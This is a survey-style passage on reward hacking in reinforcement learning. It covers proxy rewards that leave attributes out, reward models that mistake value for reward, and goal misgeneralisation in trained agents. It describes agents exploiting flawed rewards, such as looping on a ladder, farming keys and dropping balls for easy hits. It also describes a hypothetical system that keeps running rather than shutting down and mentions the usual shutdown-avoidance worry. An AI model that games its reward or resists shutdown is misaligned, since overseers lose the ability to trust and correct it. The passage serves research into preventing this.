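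With a finite set of policies, a useful unhackable proxy can exist without matching the true ranking exactly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the conditions for this result. If each policy is represented as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, the points must not all lie on one line. The theorem only establishes that such a proxy exists, so the designer still has to find it.

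Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts every pair of policies, including policies that training would never find. A dishwashing robot could in principle solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, which is enough to make the dishwashing reward hackable. Almost any reward for reaching a subgoal will be hackable in this sense, so the definition can't be used to separate good subgoals from bad ones. Still, it shows that a designer who gives a flexible worker such a reward can't expect a guarantee covering every policy the worker might learn.

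### Proxies that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows that optimising a proxy can cause unlimited loss if the proxy omits something that competes for resources. In the paper's model, people value several attributes of the world, the proxy depends on only some of them, and limited resources prevent the attributes from all rising indefinitely.

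They illustrate the model with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The true utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement.

Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and the other two attributes start at 7 each, giving a true utility of 16. No attribute can fall below 0. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, utility rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5. It then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement reach 7.07 each and the other two reach 0. The proxy rises throughout, from 2 to 14.1.

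The proxy worked well at first because it covered the two attributes that added the most utility per unit of resource spent on them, a measure Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call sensitivity. In this example, revenue starts with a sensitivity of 1/2 and diversity with 1/14. By the time all four attributes equal 5, every sensitivity is 1/10, and increasing revenue further reduces total utility.

Their main theorem says that optimising any incomplete proxy eventually drives utility below any chosen level if two conditions hold. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable, and at least one attribute the proxy omits must be able to get sufficiently bad. A robot rewarded for reaching a doorway quickly might likewise drain its battery or shake its parcel to pieces, but it has an incentive to do so only if that makes it faster.

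One remedy is to forbid the robot from changing anything the proxy omits, but this means protecting things that nobody has listed. Another is to keep updating the proxy so that it contains the attributes with the highest current sensitivity. This is guaranteed to work only if the robot wastes no resources and moves slowly between updates, and someone knows the current sensitivities. A manager that sets a new subgoal every few steps could do something similar, but a learned manager has only estimates of the sensitivities.

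### Why the path turns

Karwowski and colleagues explain the rise and fall of the true return geometrically. They represent each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, discounting later steps. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension for every pair of state and action. The points for all policies fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners are policies that never act at random. A policy's expected return is the sum of its frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. A reward function is therefore a direction in this space, and training moves the policy in that direction.

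The angle between two rewards measures how much they disagree, ignoring differences that no policy can affect. At 0°, they rank all policies identically. When the angle is below 90°, a policy in the interior of the polytope that moves straight in the proxy's direction also gains true reward. Eventually it reaches a face of the polytope and has to turn to follow it.

In a two-dimensional example, a robot can make up to 1 unit of progress towards a delivery and spend up to 2 units of time at checkpoints. The proxy reward gives 2 points per unit of progress and 1 per unit of checkpoint time. The true reward also gives 2 points per unit of progress but subtracts 1 per unit of checkpoint time. The angle between the two reward vectors is about 53°.

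| Stage of training | Checkpoint time | Progress | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reaches the face | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Reaches the corner | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

At first, the true return rises because the gain from progress outweighs the loss from checkpoint time. Once progress reaches its maximum, the proxy can rise only through checkpoint time, where the proxy and true rewards conflict. A real task has many such limits, and each time optimisation reaches one and changes direction, the true return may start to fall. This risk is lower when the angle between the two rewards is small.

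The proxy also rises more slowly after each turn. In the sketch, it gains 2.24 per unit of distance before the face and 1 per unit afterwards. Karwowski and colleagues use this slowdown to decide when to stop training. If the angle is at most θ, the designer should stop once the gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's reward vector. Here that threshold is 0.8 × 2.24 = 1.79, so training stops at the face, where the true return is highest.

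The rule is pessimistic because it stops as soon as the true return could fall under any reward within the angle. A true reward of 0.4 for progress and 2.2 for checkpoint time is also about 53° from the proxy. If the designer wanted this reward, continuing from the face to the corner would raise the true return from 1.5 to 4.8, and stopping at the face would miss that gain.

The rule prevented every fall in the true return, including those that ordinary training produced in 19.3% of the experiments, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of environment. It seems worth using only where a fall would be very harmful. The guarantee also fails if the designer underestimates θ, which is hard to estimate without some access to the true reward.

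Skalse and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Alexander Pan and others tested hand-built proxies and found reward hacking in five of nine settings.

### Is reward hacking unavoidable?

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, claim that it is, whatever the method of training or evaluation. They adapt a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that workers with several duties neglect the ones that are hard to measure. In the new model, an agent divides limited effort among *N* aspects of quality, with diminishing returns on each, and the evaluation covers only *K* of them. The agent acts as if each aspect had the weight

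$$\tilde{w}_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{if the evaluation covers it} \\ (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{if not} \end{cases}$$

Here *w*ᵢ is the aspect's true importance, *r*ᵢ is its reward in the evaluation, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. Aspects outside the evaluation lose relative weight, so the agent spends too little effort on them.

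Suppose two aspects matter equally, the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it, and the agent has 10 units of effort. The best split is 5 and 5, for a total quality of 4.47. If the evaluation covers only one aspect, with *w* and *r* both 1 and λ at 0.5, the agent spends 8 on that aspect and 2 on the other, for a total of 4.24. Wang and Huang prove that some loss is certain, but here it is only 5%, rising to 23% when λ is 0.9.

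This is also a milder failure than decoupling. Wang and Huang count any departure from the ideal split of effort as reward hacking, but in their proven results the agent still improves on every aspect when it has more effort to spend. They conjecture, but have not proved, that a sufficiently capable agent would start to undermine its own evaluation, and that more capability could then make the outcome worse.

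Wang and Huang's proof covers only evaluations that leave some aspects out altogether, so it doesn't establish that no evaluation can escape the problem. They argue that a single overall score can't solve it, because one number can't carry the information in *N* aspects. But the weighted sum of all *N* aspects is also a single number, and an agent that maximises it will choose the ideal split. The score only has to rank outcomes correctly. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe the difficulty more practically in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*: a flawed evaluator may give a valid proof and a fabricated one the same score, and telling them apart takes too much work to do for everything.

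Wang and Huang acknowledge that their result doesn't apply if the evaluation covers every aspect, as formal verification sometimes can. They also acknowledge that the same effort may serve two aspects, which makes the loss smaller. For example, if careful reasoning improves both accuracy and coherence, rewarding accuracy will also improve coherence.

They also argue that the problem gets worse without bound as agents gain more tools. Each tool adds one aspect of quality, which is whether the agent uses it correctly, and a fixed fraction of the pairs of tools add one aspect each. If that fraction is 20%, 10 tools create 19 aspects and 100 tools create 1,090. An evaluation with one check per tool then covers 53% of the aspects for 10 tools and 9% for 100.

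Lower coverage can also reduce the loss. With the same square-root returns, equal weights and λ of 0.5, the loss falls from 5.0% to 3.3% because an evaluation that covers very few aspects causes little distortion. The loss would grow if those few aspects carried much larger rewards. The argument about tools therefore needs an assumption about how rewards change as coverage falls, and the fraction of tools that interact may also change.

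### From one level to several

The four mechanisms can occur at any link in a hierarchy, and the noise calculation covers any number of levels if its assumptions hold. The hackability theorem applies to a worker's reward and the true reward if both depend on the same states and actions. But it isn't enough to check each link separately, because, as Skalse and colleagues point out, unhackability doesn't carry across a chain. Suppose a robot has only three possible policies:

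| Policy | True return | Manager's reward | Worker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver slowly, parcel intact | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Deliver quickly, parcel damaged | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The manager's reward ties the two deliveries, so it never reverses the true ranking. The worker's reward never reverses the manager's ranking either, yet the worker gets the most reward by damaging the parcel. The worker's reward and the true reward are therefore hackable, even though each neighbouring pair of rewards is unhackable.

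Angles between rewards can add up in a similar way. If a manager's reward is 50° from the true reward and the worker's is 50° from the manager's, the worker's may be up to 100° from the true reward. Training the worker could then lower the true return from the first step.

The other results concern a single agent. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model one robot with one proxy at a time, and Wang and Huang leave multi-agent systems to future work. Karwowski and colleagues assume a fixed environment, so the polytope is fixed too. A manager's environment includes the worker, so the polytope changes as the worker learns. A stopping point that is safe for one version of the worker may therefore be too late for the next.

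## Reward models that treat means as ends, 2018–2026

The theorems about hackability and angles between rewards assume that someone has written down the proxy. Many designers now train a reward model instead, and it may learn to reward promising situations as well as successes. Although nobody chose to reward those situations, the agent then has an incentive to keep returning to them, like the delivery robot that shuttled between checkpoints.

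### How expectations get into the reward

In the method popularised by *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a person watches pairs of short clips of the agent and picks the better clip in each pair. The reward model gives every step a number, r̂, and training adjusts these numbers until they predict the choices. For two clips *h* and *h*′, the method assumes that the person chooses *h* with probability

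$$P(h \succ h') = \sigma\Bigl(\sum_{s \in h} \hat r(s) - \sum_{s \in h'} \hat r(s)\Bigr)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference of 0 into a probability of 0.5 and a difference of 2 into 0.88.

This formula assumes that people judge a clip only by the reward collected in it, known as its partial return. Suppose one clip ends with the delivery robot at the last checkpoint and another ends with it facing a wall. Neither contains a delivery, so both have a true partial return of 0, and under the formula people would choose each about half the time. In practice almost everyone would choose the first. The reward model can match those choices only by giving the checkpoint more reward than the wall.

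Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, describe such choices with the bootstrapped return, which adds the value of the clip's last state:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t) + V(s_T)$$

Here *V* is the person's own estimate of the reward still to come, which may be wrong. For example, someone who believes that a robot leaving a grid on the left will reappear on the right may prefer a clip of it moving away from its target. Marklund and Van Roy note that the 2017 experiments had already produced learned rewards that reflected anticipated reward.

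### Loops in Atari games

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents on nine games without showing them the score. In most experiments, a program labelled clips of play, each about 1.7 seconds long, by comparing the points earned in them. In others, contractors labelled the clips and were told to judge only the outcome visible in the clip.

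The contractors' labels produced clearly worse agents than the program's in three games. In Pong and Breakout, contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain by dropping the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down deaths, which don't lower the game score, and the agent became passive. They also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. Ibarz and colleagues report that this created "reward pits", in which the agent repeated fruitless behaviour instead of exploring. The contractors also mislabelled 5% to 10% of pairs, and Montezuma's Revenge was especially sensitive to such mistakes. In a fourth game, Beamrider, their labels worked better than the program's, probably because the extra guidance happened to be good.

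In a separate experiment, the researchers took a reward model from a successful run, stopped updating it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the model's predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed. The researchers attribute this to loopholes in the learned reward and link to videos of the agents, but they don't describe the agents' behavior in the text.

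Marklund and colleagues described these behaviors seven years later. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder to reach a key, but it stays on the top rung indefinitely. In Private Eye, it paces left and right below a window where a suspect is hiding. They interpret both behaviors as the result of a learned reward for states from which success is likely. The Private Eye agent also jumps at the suspect a few times and misses, which they attribute to a separate fault, a reward for nearly catching the suspect.

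Their interpretation fits the behaviour, but human expectations may not have been the cause. The frozen models seem to have learned from the program's labels, because Ibarz and colleagues took each model from the best of several runs and had only one run per game with human labels. The program only compares points, so it doesn't anticipate the key. However, a reward model only has to get the total for each clip right, so it could have spread the reward for the key over the moments on the ladder that usually come just before it. Ibarz and colleagues suggest something similar. They found that the learned rewards matched the true ones less well over short stretches of play, which lets an agent exploit badly timed rewards, and a better model of human choice would not fix that.

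In these experiments, exploitation persisted only when the reward model was frozen. If labelling continued during training, annotators could give a loop lower ratings once it became common, and the reward model then stopped rewarding it.

### The three-state example

Marklund and colleagues built a very small environment to show how little reward at an intermediate state is needed to cause such a loop.

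| State | True reward | If the agent stays | If the agent moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | remains there | reaches the intermediate state with probability ε, otherwise remains |
| Intermediate | −1 | remains there | reaches the terminal state |
| Terminal | *M* | returns to the common state | returns to the common state |

The run never ends, and a policy's score is its average true reward per step. The figures below are calculated from the paper's general formulas with *M* = 20 and ε = 0.01.

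An agent that always moves spends 100 steps on average in the common state, then one in each of the other two. Each round of 102 steps earns 20 − 1 = 19, or 0.186 per step, which is the best possible score. The worst possible policy moves to the intermediate state and stays there, for a score of −1 per step.

Now suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives a reward of *x* at the intermediate state. Staying there earns *x* per step, while a full round earns 20 + *x* over 102 steps, so staying is better when

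$$x > \frac{20+x}{102}, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad x > \tfrac{20}{101} \approx 0.198.$$

A reward of 0.2 at the intermediate state makes the worst policy optimal, even though it is only a hundredth of the reward for success. The first step there in each round is necessary, but each further step loses the designer a point.

To connect this with human choices, Marklund and colleagues define conflation. A proxy r̂ conflates reward and value if

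$$c\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

for some *c* > 0, some constant *k* and some β between 0 and 1, excluding 0. The constants only change the proxy's scale and zero point, which don't affect which policy is best. β is the degree of conflation, so at 10% the proxy is nine parts reward and one part value. *V*\* is the reward that the best policy can expect from a state onwards, measured relative to its long-run average. If we set the common state's value to 0, the intermediate state is worth 18.6 and the terminal state 19.8. The intermediate state is worth so much because an agent there has finished the long wait and is one move from a reward of 20.

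At 5% conflation, the proxy reward at the intermediate state is about −0.02, and the best policy under the proxy is still the right one. The best policy changes at 6.1%, and at 10% the proxy reward is 0.96 and the agent stays in the intermediate state.

The paper's first theorem generalises this. For any minimum degree of conflation, however small, if *M* is large enough and ε is small enough, every policy that maximises the proxy earns −1 per step. The proof's conditions are stricter than necessary. For 10% conflation, they require *M* above 900, though the calculation above shows that 20 can be enough. The next table, also calculated from the paper's formulas, gives the degree of conflation above which the agent stays at the intermediate state.

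| ε | *M* | Best true reward per step | Conflation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 4.75 | 63% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 1.58 | 17% |
| 0.01 | 20 | 0.19 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 9.79 | 1.1% |

When the agent can return to the terminal state every few steps, only a badly distorted reward will keep it away. More surprisingly, making success more rewarding lowers the threshold (last row), because it also raises the value of being one step from success. So a designer can't count on a larger final reward to solve the problem if people's expectations rise with it.

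Marklund and colleagues also explain the result geometrically, by plotting the share of time each policy spends in the three states. The possible shares form a triangle, which is very flat when ε is small because no policy can visit the terminal state often. A slight change in the reward's direction can then move the optimum from one corner to another. With the numbers used here, the true reward and the harmful proxy are about 3° apart in the plane of the triangle. Karwowski and colleagues found that small angles make a fall in the true return less likely, but in this environment a small angle gives almost no protection.

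### What the standard method recovers

Does learning from choices really produce such a proxy? The paper's second theorem says that it can produce something worse. Suppose each pair of clips shows two single moves from the same state, one ending in *s*₁ and the other in *s*₁′. If people choose by bootstrapped return, the reward at the shared starting state cancels, and the choice depends only on *V*(*s*₁) − *V*(*s*₁′). The standard method attributes the same choice to r̂(*s*₁) − r̂(*s*₁′). With unlimited data the two differences must match, so if chains of comparisons link all the states,

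$$\hat r(s) = V(s) + \text{constant}$$

The method has learned the value function and labelled it as reward, which is 100% conflation. In the three-state example, a third theorem shows that the agent then adopts the worst policy whenever *M* exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is about 1.01 for ε = 0.01.

Real datasets are limited, which matters here. With *M* = 20, the intermediate state is worth 18.6 more than the common one, so the formula predicts that people will choose the common state about once in 120 million comparisons. No real dataset could show how large such a gap is. But the reward model doesn't have to learn the gap accurately to make staying optimal. If it correctly learns that the terminal state is worth 1.2 more than the intermediate one, any learned gap above 0.012 between the intermediate and common states is enough.

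Longer clips help somewhat, because a person counts the value only once, at the end, while the clip contains many steps of real reward. Marklund and colleagues expect the reward learned from longer clips to be a mixture of reward and value. They say this still leads to severe misalignment, though their proof covers only clips of a single move.

### Which environments are vulnerable?

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make the example so fragile:

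- some states offer a high reward but the agent can't visit them often;
- other states have a high value and are easy to visit often, but earn well below the average reward.

The first makes an agent prefer waiting near success to succeeding, and the second makes that waiting harmful. If the intermediate state had a true reward of 0 instead of −1, an agent stuck there would miss out on about 0.2 reward per step but do no further damage.

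Montezuma's Revenge seems to have both properties, since the agent can stay on the ladder indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues say the agent cannot return to the goal because the game ends there. That is probably too strong for this experiment, because Ibarz and colleagues joined successive games into one continuous run, but returning would still take much longer than standing still.

They also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment often asks patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for progressively longer. A reward model trained on choices between therapists' transcripts might reward each short success. Because a cured patient stops coming, which ends the rewards, the highest-scoring policy could be to repeat the one-minute exercise and never build up to a cure. The provider would presumably notice and correct this, but the system might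 then settle on another intermediate step.

In another of their examples, the designer wants an AI system to shut down, and the reward model gives some reward for each step towards doing so. The system may then keep running to go on taking those steps. The usual worry is different: that a system will avoid being switched off because it can't achieve its goals afterwards.

The therapist and shutdown examples are thought experiments, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge how little they have proved. Their first theorem covers one environment with three states, and they leave a general version to future work. They also think their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real systems, because a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. A learned reward that only roughly resembles such a mixture might do the same harm, but they have no formal account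 of that case.

Marklund and colleagues published the paper in March 2026 in the proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference. There doesn't yet seem to be a direct reply, or an experiment that measures how much a trained reward model conflates reward with value. Such an experiment should be feasible in an environment small enough to calculate the true values, by checking how closely a mixture of reward and value matches the learned reward. The nearest human evidence the paper discusses is from 2015, when Mark Ho and others found that people training an agent often gave feedback on how good an action was. An agent that treated this feedback as reward could learn to remain in states that earned nothing.

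### Why a change in value is safer than the value

Under the shaping theorem, a designer can add the discounted change in value to the reward without changing the best policy, because the changes cancel over a run. Adding the value itself favours policies that linger in valuable states, because the values don't cancel. In the three-state example, without discounting, adding the value gives the agent an extra 18.6 for every step spent at the intermediate state, while adding the change in value gives it nothing extra. Over a full round, the changes are +18.6, +1.2 and −19.8, which sum to zero.

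*ViStep-RL* (2026), which concerns agents that work from images, applies the same reasoning to rewards based on a progress score. An agent that loops earns nothing overall if it is rewarded for changes in the score, but it keeps earning if it is rewarded for the current score at every step. Suppose the final answer is worth 20% of the score. An agent that reaches 80% on its first step and stays there without answering collects 8 points over 10 steps, while one that progresses evenly and finishes on the tenth step collects 5.5.

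People's choices don't determine which of the two kinds of reward a model will learn. If two clips start in the same state, values and changes in value explain the choice equally well, because subtracting the starting state's value from both clips doesn't affect the comparison. But a reward model that receives only the current state can't represent a change, because it has no information about the previous state. Ibarz and colleagues' reward model received only a few recent frames. They left out the agent's actions because including them hadn't improved the results.

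### When the model learns advantages

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, studied reward models that do take the action into account. They assumed that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far its actions fall short of the best ones available. The standard method then learns an estimate of the optimal advantage,

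$$A_*(s,a) = Q_*(s,a) - V_*(s)$$

where *Q*\* is the return from taking action *a* and acting optimally afterwards. The advantage is 0 for the best action in a state and negative for any other.

If the advantage estimate is exact, using it as a reward does no harm. The most an agent can earn is 0, and only by always choosing a best action. In the three-state example, staying at the intermediate state has an advantage of −1.2 and moving on has 0, so the agent moves on. Knox and colleagues point out that potential-based shaping gives the same reward when the potential is the true value function.

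Learned estimates have errors, however. The clips in each pair are also the same length, so adding a constant to every estimate doesn't change the predicted choices, and the data can't establish that the best action should score exactly 0. If the best actions around a ten-step loop each score 0.01, a lap earns 0.1, and without discounting the agent can earn an unlimited total by never finishing its task. If they each score −0.01, looping loses reward, and the agent will try to end the episode even when it should continue.

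Knox and colleagues tested this in 90 small grid worlds with simulated preferences. They compared agents that used the estimated advantage as a reward with agents that took the action with the highest estimated advantage. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and in 73 of those the total reward around the best loop correctly predicted which did better. They also included clips that continue after an episode ends, where every further step has a reward of 0. This gave the model a fixed zero point and brought the highest estimates closer to 0, though not all the way.

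They conclude that mistaking advantage for reward is "not ruinous" on average, which may help explain why the standard method often works, but that it frequently biases agents towards or away from finishing. Marklund and colleagues summarise the same experiments more harshly, saying that agents perform poorly with an approximate advantage. Few runs differed, which supports the milder reading. But an average can hide the most important cases, in which an agent fails completely because it never finishes its task.

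### Separating reward from value

One remedy is to make people's choices fit whatever formula the learning method assumes, which Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Showing people each clip's partial return or regret worked well, but calculating these requires knowing the true reward. Training people to judge clips in a particular way also worked, but in a follow-up experiment that asked them to apply the training to a new task, it had no effect for one of the formulas, perhaps because the exercise was too tiring. Rewording the question helped only for some formulas and in some settings. Ibarz and colleagues' contractors were told to judge only what they saw and still rewarded promising behaviour, so a simple instruction probably isn't enough. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not study choices that follow the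 bootstrapped return.

*SP3O* (2026) trains the agent directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. Its formula falls between partial return and regret, and includes an estimate of future return.

Marklund and Van Roy still fit a reward function to the person's choices, but they fit a value function along with it, so that the value function can account for what the person expects to happen after each clip. They prove that this recovers a reward that ranks whole futures as the person would, even if the person is wrong about how the environment works. The proof assumes that some reward function can express the person's preferences, and that the person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following from it. If people do judge clips by partial return, adding the value function does little harm, because it can be 0 everywhere.

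They tested the method on a 5-by-5 grid with two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner. One of them wrongly believed the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. The two made different choices, but the method recovered the same reward from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1, with rewards ranging from 0 to 1. Learning was faster when both clips in a pair ended in the same state, because the value of that state then cancels and only the reward along the way can explain the choice.

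An error of 0.1 would be too large for the three-state example. With *M* = 20 and ε = 0.01, overestimating the intermediate state's reward by 0.057 on the same scale is enough to keep the agent there.

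## Subgoals that persist after they stop being useful, 2019–2026

When a reward model scores a promising situation as a success, a better reward would solve the problem. But an agent can also learn to pursue a subgoal for its own sake from a correct reward, like the delivery robot in the example, which followed checkpoints even though they earned it no reward.

### Subgoal stomp and goal displacement

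In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher at the Singularity Institute, discussed a failure he called "subgoal stomp", in which an AI pursues a subgoal in a way that damages the goal behind it. For example, an AI asked to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, might decide that it needs more computing power and turn all the matter in the solar system into computers, killing the person who asked. In an April 2001 email, *Re: Singurapture*, Yudkowsky applied the phrase to a joke about a computer that plans to end an epidemic and bring peace by eliminating humanity.

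Yudkowsky thought this could happen if the AI looked only a short way ahead and foresaw what the subgoal would gain but not what it would destroy. It could also happen if a designer gave the AI a final goal that the designer wanted only as a means to something else. The instruction would then lack what Yudkowsky called the parent-goal context, which here includes the facts that somebody has to be alive to hear the proof and that nobody wants it at the expense of six billion lives. Workers in a feudal hierarchy receive their subgoals in much the same form, because information hiding prevents them from seeing the larger task.

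He also mentioned subgoals that go out of date because a change in the main goal takes time to reach everything that depends on it. His remedy was to verify the path from the main goal to the subgoal.

Yudkowsky didn't expect any of this to surprise careful developers. He thought an AI able to rebuild the solar system should be clever enough to notice the harm, and that smaller mistakes of the same kind should appear in the laboratory first. But his remedy assumes an AI that stores its goals explicitly, with a link from each subgoal to the goal that justifies it. A neural network trained by trial and error usually doesn't store its goals this way, so a programmer may find no link to verify.

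The wiki of the online forum LessWrong uses "subgoal stomp" more narrowly, for cases in which the subgoal replaces the original goal. It equates this with goal displacement, an older idea from sociology. In *Social Structure and Anomie* (1938), Robert Merton described groups in which activities that began as means become ends in themselves. He later applied the idea to bureaucracies, where promotions, pay rises and pensions encourage officials to follow the rules. An official may come to value the rules for their own sake and apply them even when doing so defeats their purpose.

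### Two ways to behave well in training

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, asked how a trained network could end up with a goal of its own. They consider a network that has learned to search for actions that serve some objective, which they call the mesa-objective. The base objective is the one that training uses to score the network. If the network pursues its own objective perfectly, training chooses the weights θ according to

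$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \mathbb{E}\bigl[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\bigr], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\bigl[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\bigr]$$

Training scores only the policy π, so any mesa-objective that produces the right behaviour on the training tasks will score well. Hubinger and colleagues use the example of a robot that should keep a floor clean to describe two simple ways a wrong objective can do this.

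| | Side-effect alignment | Instrumental alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Causal direction in training | learned goal → true objective | true objective → learned goal |
| What the robot wants | to sweep dusty floors as often as possible | to get as much dust as possible into its vacuum cleaner |
| Why the floor gets clean | sweeping a floor cleans it | the floor is the easiest source of dust |
| How it fails later | it scatters the dust and sweeps it up again | it vacuums the soil out of a potted plant |

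Side-effect alignment and instrumental alignment are easy to confuse. A subgoal that has become an end in itself is an example of side-effect alignment, because pursuing it achieves the true objective as a side effect. In instrumental alignment, the agent pursues the true objective as a means to its own. The two can also combine. A robot whose objective is to move fast may tidy the floor to clear its path, which pleases an owner who wants a tidy room, until the robot finds another way to go faster.

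During training, both robots would pass the intervention test for decoupling, because the methods they use then to sweep more or collect more dust in the bag also make the floor cleaner. They would fail only when a new method became available, as in the causal form of Goodhart's law. Repeating the test in the training environment would therefore not reveal this failure.

### Why training favours the means

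Consider a maze in which an agent earns 1 for each chest it opens and nothing for picking up the keys that open them. Many training methods use a critic, a network that estimates the return from each state. After each move, they adjust the agent's choices using a quantity such as

$$r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

where *V* is the critic's estimate. Suppose the critic has learned that a key usually leads to a chest, and picking one up raises its estimate from 1 to 1.8. The reward at that moment is 0 but, without discounting, the sum is 0 + 1.8 − 1 = 0.8, so training makes the agent more likely to pick up keys. The agent gets this encouragement immediately, even if the chest is fifty moves away.

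The critic correctly assigns value to the key, and the reward function gives reward only for chests, so this isn't conflation. But after training, the agent acts without the critic, and it may keep the habit of going for keys without representing why they were worth having.

An untrained agent also has more chances to learn about keys than about chests. If it finds a key in half its runs and opens a chest in half of those, keys give it twice as many chances to learn. Keys are simple to recognise too, but to collect only as many as it needs, an agent must compare the keys it holds with the remaining chests. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expect agents to learn such substitutes, which depend on simpler features or provide more frequent feedback than the intended objective.

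Hubinger and colleagues add that a good substitute saves the agent work. They compare training with evolution, which gave humans a direct dislike of pain. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe might slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later. A substitute saves more work in a complex environment, which also contains more possible substitutes. This benefit depends on a fairly stable relationship between the substitute and the true objective.

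Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that training may find the substitute first. A robot that wants to sweep only has to predict how its actions affect sweeping. To pursue cleanliness, it must also predict how sweeping affects cleanliness, and training may not develop that extra ability until the robot's other abilities are in place. They offer these arguments informally and didn't test them. But the earlier experiment with hunger and thirst supports the part of the reasoning that says valuing a means can be useful to an agent, at least while its environment stays the same, since penalising thirst helped an agent with a limited lifetime.

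### More keys than chests

Langosco and colleagues studied goal misgeneralisation by testing agents in changed environments. In this kind of failure, an agent stays competent in new conditions but acts as if it were pursuing a different goal from the one it was trained for. This differs from ordinary incompetence, where the agent gets stuck or wanders about.

In the "Keys and Chests" experiment, based on a 2019 proposal by Matthew Barnett, the agent saw mazes as images and earned a reward for each chest it opened. Opening a chest used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

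If the agent has time to use its keys, the number of chests it opens is the smaller of *k*, the keys it collects, and *c*, the chests in the maze:

$$G(k) = \min(k, c)$$

An extra key is worth 1 while *k* is below *c*, and nothing after that. With 3 keys and 10 chests, every key is worth 1, but with 10 keys and 3 chests, only the first three are worth anything. Collecting the other seven also takes time, which lowers the value of any chest opened later. Langosco and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.999, so a chest opened 200 moves later than necessary is worth about 82% as much.

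In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the pictures of the keys it already held, which the game displays in a corner of the screen, instead of opening the remaining chests.

Langosco and colleagues describe the agent as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. This works well when chests are plentiful, because the agent comes across them anyway. They report a much lower return in the test mazes, but not how often the agent collected useless keys or how much this reduced the return. The agent's attempts to collect keys from the display are perhaps the most informative detail, because they suggest that it was responding to a key's appearance rather than its use.

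More training mazes of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because none would have contained a useless key. The agents needed a different kind of variety. In another experiment, agents in a platform game ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin they were supposed to collect, because the coin had always been at the end during training. Moving the coin to a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

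### Choosing mazes that expose the difference

A designer can't tell which 2% of levels to add without knowing which substitute goal the agent has learned. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tried to find such levels automatically. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent can do as well as possible on the substitute goal while doing badly on the true one.

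Their first theorem shows why ordinary training can miss the problem. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1, distinguishing levels make up a share α of training, and training stops when the average return is within ε of the best possible. If α is no larger than ε, some policy that fully pursues the substitute goal meets this stopping condition. For example, if 1% of levels are distinguishing, failing completely on all of them lowers the average return by only 0.01. But if every level is distinguishing after deployment, the same policy may get a return of zero. The theorem proves that this can happen, but doesn't establish how often a real network will learn such a policy.

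The alternative is to train for the level on which the agent does worst compared with what was possible. The shortfall is called regret, and the agent minimises its largest value over all levels *m*:

$$\min_\pi \max_m \bigl[V^*(m) - V^\pi(m)\bigr]$$

Here *V*\*(*m*) is the best possible return on the level and *V*^π(*m*) is the agent's return. If the agent can see the whole level, some policy has zero regret on every level. A policy within ε of that ideal therefore gets a return at most ε below the best possible on any level in the set, however rare the level was in training.

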